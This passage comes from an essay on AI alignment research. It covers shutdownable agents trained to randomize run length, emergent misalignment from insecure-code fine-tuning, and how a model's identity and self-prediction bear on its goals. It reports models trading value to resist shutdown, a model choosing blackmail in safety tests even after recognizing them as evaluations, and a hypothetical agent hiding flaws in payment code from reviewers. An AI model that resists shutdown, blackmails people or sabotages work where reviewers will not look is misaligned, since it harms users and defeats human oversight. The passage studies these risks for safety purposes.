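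No utility function can represent these preferences. If the short run had the same utility as a long run with 4 coins and as one with 5, the two long runs would also have the same utility. Ordinary training in a fully observed environment wouldn't reliably produce such an agent either, since a deterministic policy is always good enough there.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, therefore changed the reward. The agent plays the same small world many times, without being able to observe or remember how long its earlier runs were. If it collects coins worth $c$ in run $i$, it receives

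$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}$$

where $m$ is the most it could have collected in a run of that length and $k$ is the number of possible lengths. The number of earlier runs of the same length is $a$, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. An agent that repeats a length too often therefore earns less.

With 32 runs, two lengths and $\lambda$ at 0.9, an agent that collects as much as it can in every run but always chooses the same length earns 15.9 points in total. If it instead picks the length by tossing a fair coin before each run, it earns 32.7 on average. Alternating between long and short would earn 32.9, so the agent must not have the memory it would need to alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that, with this reward and more than one run, any optimal policy chooses each length equally often and does as well as possible within each.

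Such an agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will press the button, so it lacks action predictability at that point, and its runs differ in length. It can still have policy knowledge. Once it has chosen a length, its later actions can be completely predictable, and it can foresee that it will collect the most coins available in that time. However, the experiments did not test what the agents knew about themselves.

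Keeping to a plan matters for such an agent too. Suppose it holds a long run with 5 coins, and someone offers to swap this for the short run, then to swap the short run for a long run with 4 coins. If the agent accepts each offer with 50% probability, it has a 25% chance of ending up with 4 coins when it could have kept 5. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, in which the agent follows a plan never to accept an option worse than one it gave up. The agent needs to follow this plan reliably, though it can remain uncertain about the length of its run.

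Thornley argues that an agent trained to press the button half the time need not resist shutdown half the time, because real choices are between lotteries, in which each action leaves some chance of a long or a short run. He proves that his condition on preferences, together with other conditions, implies that the agent will treat the probabilities of different lengths as fixed. Suppose a short run is worth 2 points and a long run 10, each equally likely, and the agent can give up 1 point to raise the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary maximizer would do so, because that raises its expected value from 6 to 8.2. Thornley's agent would compare only what it gets at each length. Giving up the point leaves it 1 point worse off in both cases, so it always refuses. In deployment, its choice about resisting shutdown could thus be entirely predictable.

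Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the reward on neural networks. They trained agents on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 with unseen layouts. They also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of similar worlds, each with a choice of five plans. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is at most 1 bit when there are two lengths.

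| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Grid agents trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grid agents trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

PPO and A2C are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The grid agents were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the random choice reduced overfitting. Usefulness does not measure total coins, because an agent gets full marks for 2 coins in a short run even if a long run offered 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the proposal aims to remove the attraction of a longer run.

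A forum post about a later version of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a test closer to real shutdown resistance, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Training lowered the average probability of their doing so from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model. After training, it was almost never their most likely choice. But under the theory, the agent should never make this trade. If an agent had a 30% chance of making it on each of ten separate occasions, it would refuse every time in only 3% of cases.

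These experiments show that training can produce agents that deliberately make one important choice at random and then act competently. But the tasks were short, and the language model made its whole plan in a single choice, so the experiments don't show whether an agent that randomizes in this way could carry out a long project.

### Whether training favours a unified character

A limited self-model might also favour agents that behave the same way everywhere. Suppose an agent can be honest or dishonest in each of 20 kinds of situation. If the 20 habits are unrelated, describing them takes 20 bits. "Always honest" or "always dishonest" takes 1 bit, and either rule with two exceptions takes about 9. If agents have to predict themselves, a change in one habit might therefore spread to the others.

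Something like this happens in language models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not behave this way.

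The new character was far from unified, because the model still answered normally most of the time. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and these models were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. So training can give a single network two characters and a rule for switching between them.

Other explanations of this spread do not involve self-prediction. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found activity inside the network that corresponds to a toxic character, and showed that changing that activity could strengthen or weaken the effect. On this account, the base model learned to represent such characters from its training text, and fine-tuning makes one of them more active. In the forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and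 colleagues (2025) trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by penalizing changes elsewhere, but found that general misalignment was a more efficient and stable way to fit the same examples. Training may therefore tend towards the broad change because it is simpler, even if the model never forecasts its own behaviour.

On a self-prediction account, the model treats its insecure code as evidence about what kind of assistant it is and acts accordingly. This also fits the security class case, since helping a student is not evidence of bad character. But the other explanations fit that case equally well. To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher could improve one model's ability to predict itself before the fine-tuning and check whether the misalignment spreads further than in an otherwise similar model.

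A model's description of itself can also affect its decisions. According to the forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, *The Artificial Self* (2026) made AI assistants choose between taking a harmful action and being shut down before reaching their goal. Changing the identity in the system prompt affected their choice about as much as changing the goal. The post concludes that alignment depends as much on the identities developers help to build as on the goals they specify. However, an identity description might work as an ordinary instruction, since "You are a careful professional" tells a model how to behave whether or not the model uses it to predict itself.

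*The Artificial Self* also found that GPT-5.2 preferred to describe itself as a mechanical process or tool, while Claude models preferred to be described as agents with coherent intentions. The forum post warns that an AI system that denies or plays down a rich self-model might be a step closer to hiding its goals. It also suggests that OpenAI may have trained its models to talk about themselves this way. If so, their answers reveal little about how well they can predict their own behaviour.

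### Goals as self-fulfilling beliefs

The same post proposes that language models are purely predictors, with no separate reward or utility function. It defines a goal as a belief that the agent considers probable and whose truth depends on the agent's own actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone who expects to pick up a glass of water and drink it. "The sun will rise" is not, because it doesn't depend on what they do, and "I will freeze" is not, because they think it unlikely.

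If this definition is right, self-prediction is part of having a goal, so an agent that could not predict itself at all would have no goals. But the definition leaves out the goals that Li and colleagues discuss. The post acknowledges that a child who dreams of an Olympic medal probably doesn't expect to win one. The post suggests treating such goals as strong biases in favour of a belief, which force other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, to adapt. It doesn't yet have a mathematical model of this.

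The definition also seems to include too much. Professor Procrastinate thinks his review will probably never appear, and whether it appears depends on his own actions, but failing to produce it is hardly his goal. To exclude such cases, the account has to distinguish outcomes that an agent steers towards from outcomes that it merely expects. A preference or a reward usually provides that distinction.

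The post's main evidence comes from safety tests in which Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. The rate varied with what it took the scenario to be, such as a puzzle or a trap. When it thought it was being evaluated, it still behaved unethically about 25% of the time. In one case it noted that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post argues that a system with stable preferences would favour the same outcome in every setting, whereas a predictor continues whatever story seems most coherent.

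Another reading is that the model cares only about real consequences, so it has no reason to avoid blackmail in a scenario it believes is fictional. Its choice might then depend on what it thinks the tester wants to see, even if its preferences about the real world are stable. To test this, researchers would have to change whether the model believes the consequences are real while keeping the story the same.

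If the model follows the most coherent story, a developer should worry about realistic situations in which misconduct is the natural next step. If it instead discounts fictional harm, the developer should worry that test results, good or bad, are weak evidence of what it will do when the harm is real.

### Consistent misalignment

A self-predictable agent can still have bad goals. Thornley's example of a misaligned agent wants only to make paperclips, and that goal has a deterministic optimal policy, just as a charitable goal does. An agent that always lies to its users can have a self-model as small and accurate as that of an agent that never lies.

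Consistency can even make a bad goal more dangerous. Suppose a harmful plan, like the 50-digit lock, needs 50 correct steps in a row. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.1% per step would raise the chance of completing it from 36% to 95%. This complements the argument in the debate about bias and variance that inconsistent errors are less worrying than a stable unintended goal.

Consistency also affects how people find hidden flaws. Suppose one agent puts a flaw into 1% of its programs at random, and another puts one into every program that handles payments and no others. A reviewer who checks 50 of the first agent's programs has a 39% chance of seeing a flaw, whatever the programs are for. If the reviewer checks 50 of the second agent's programs and none of those programs handles payments, they won't see a flaw. But once someone finds a flaw in the second agent's work, they can reproduce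 it every time by repeating the request, while the first agent would repeat its flaw only about once in 100 attempts.
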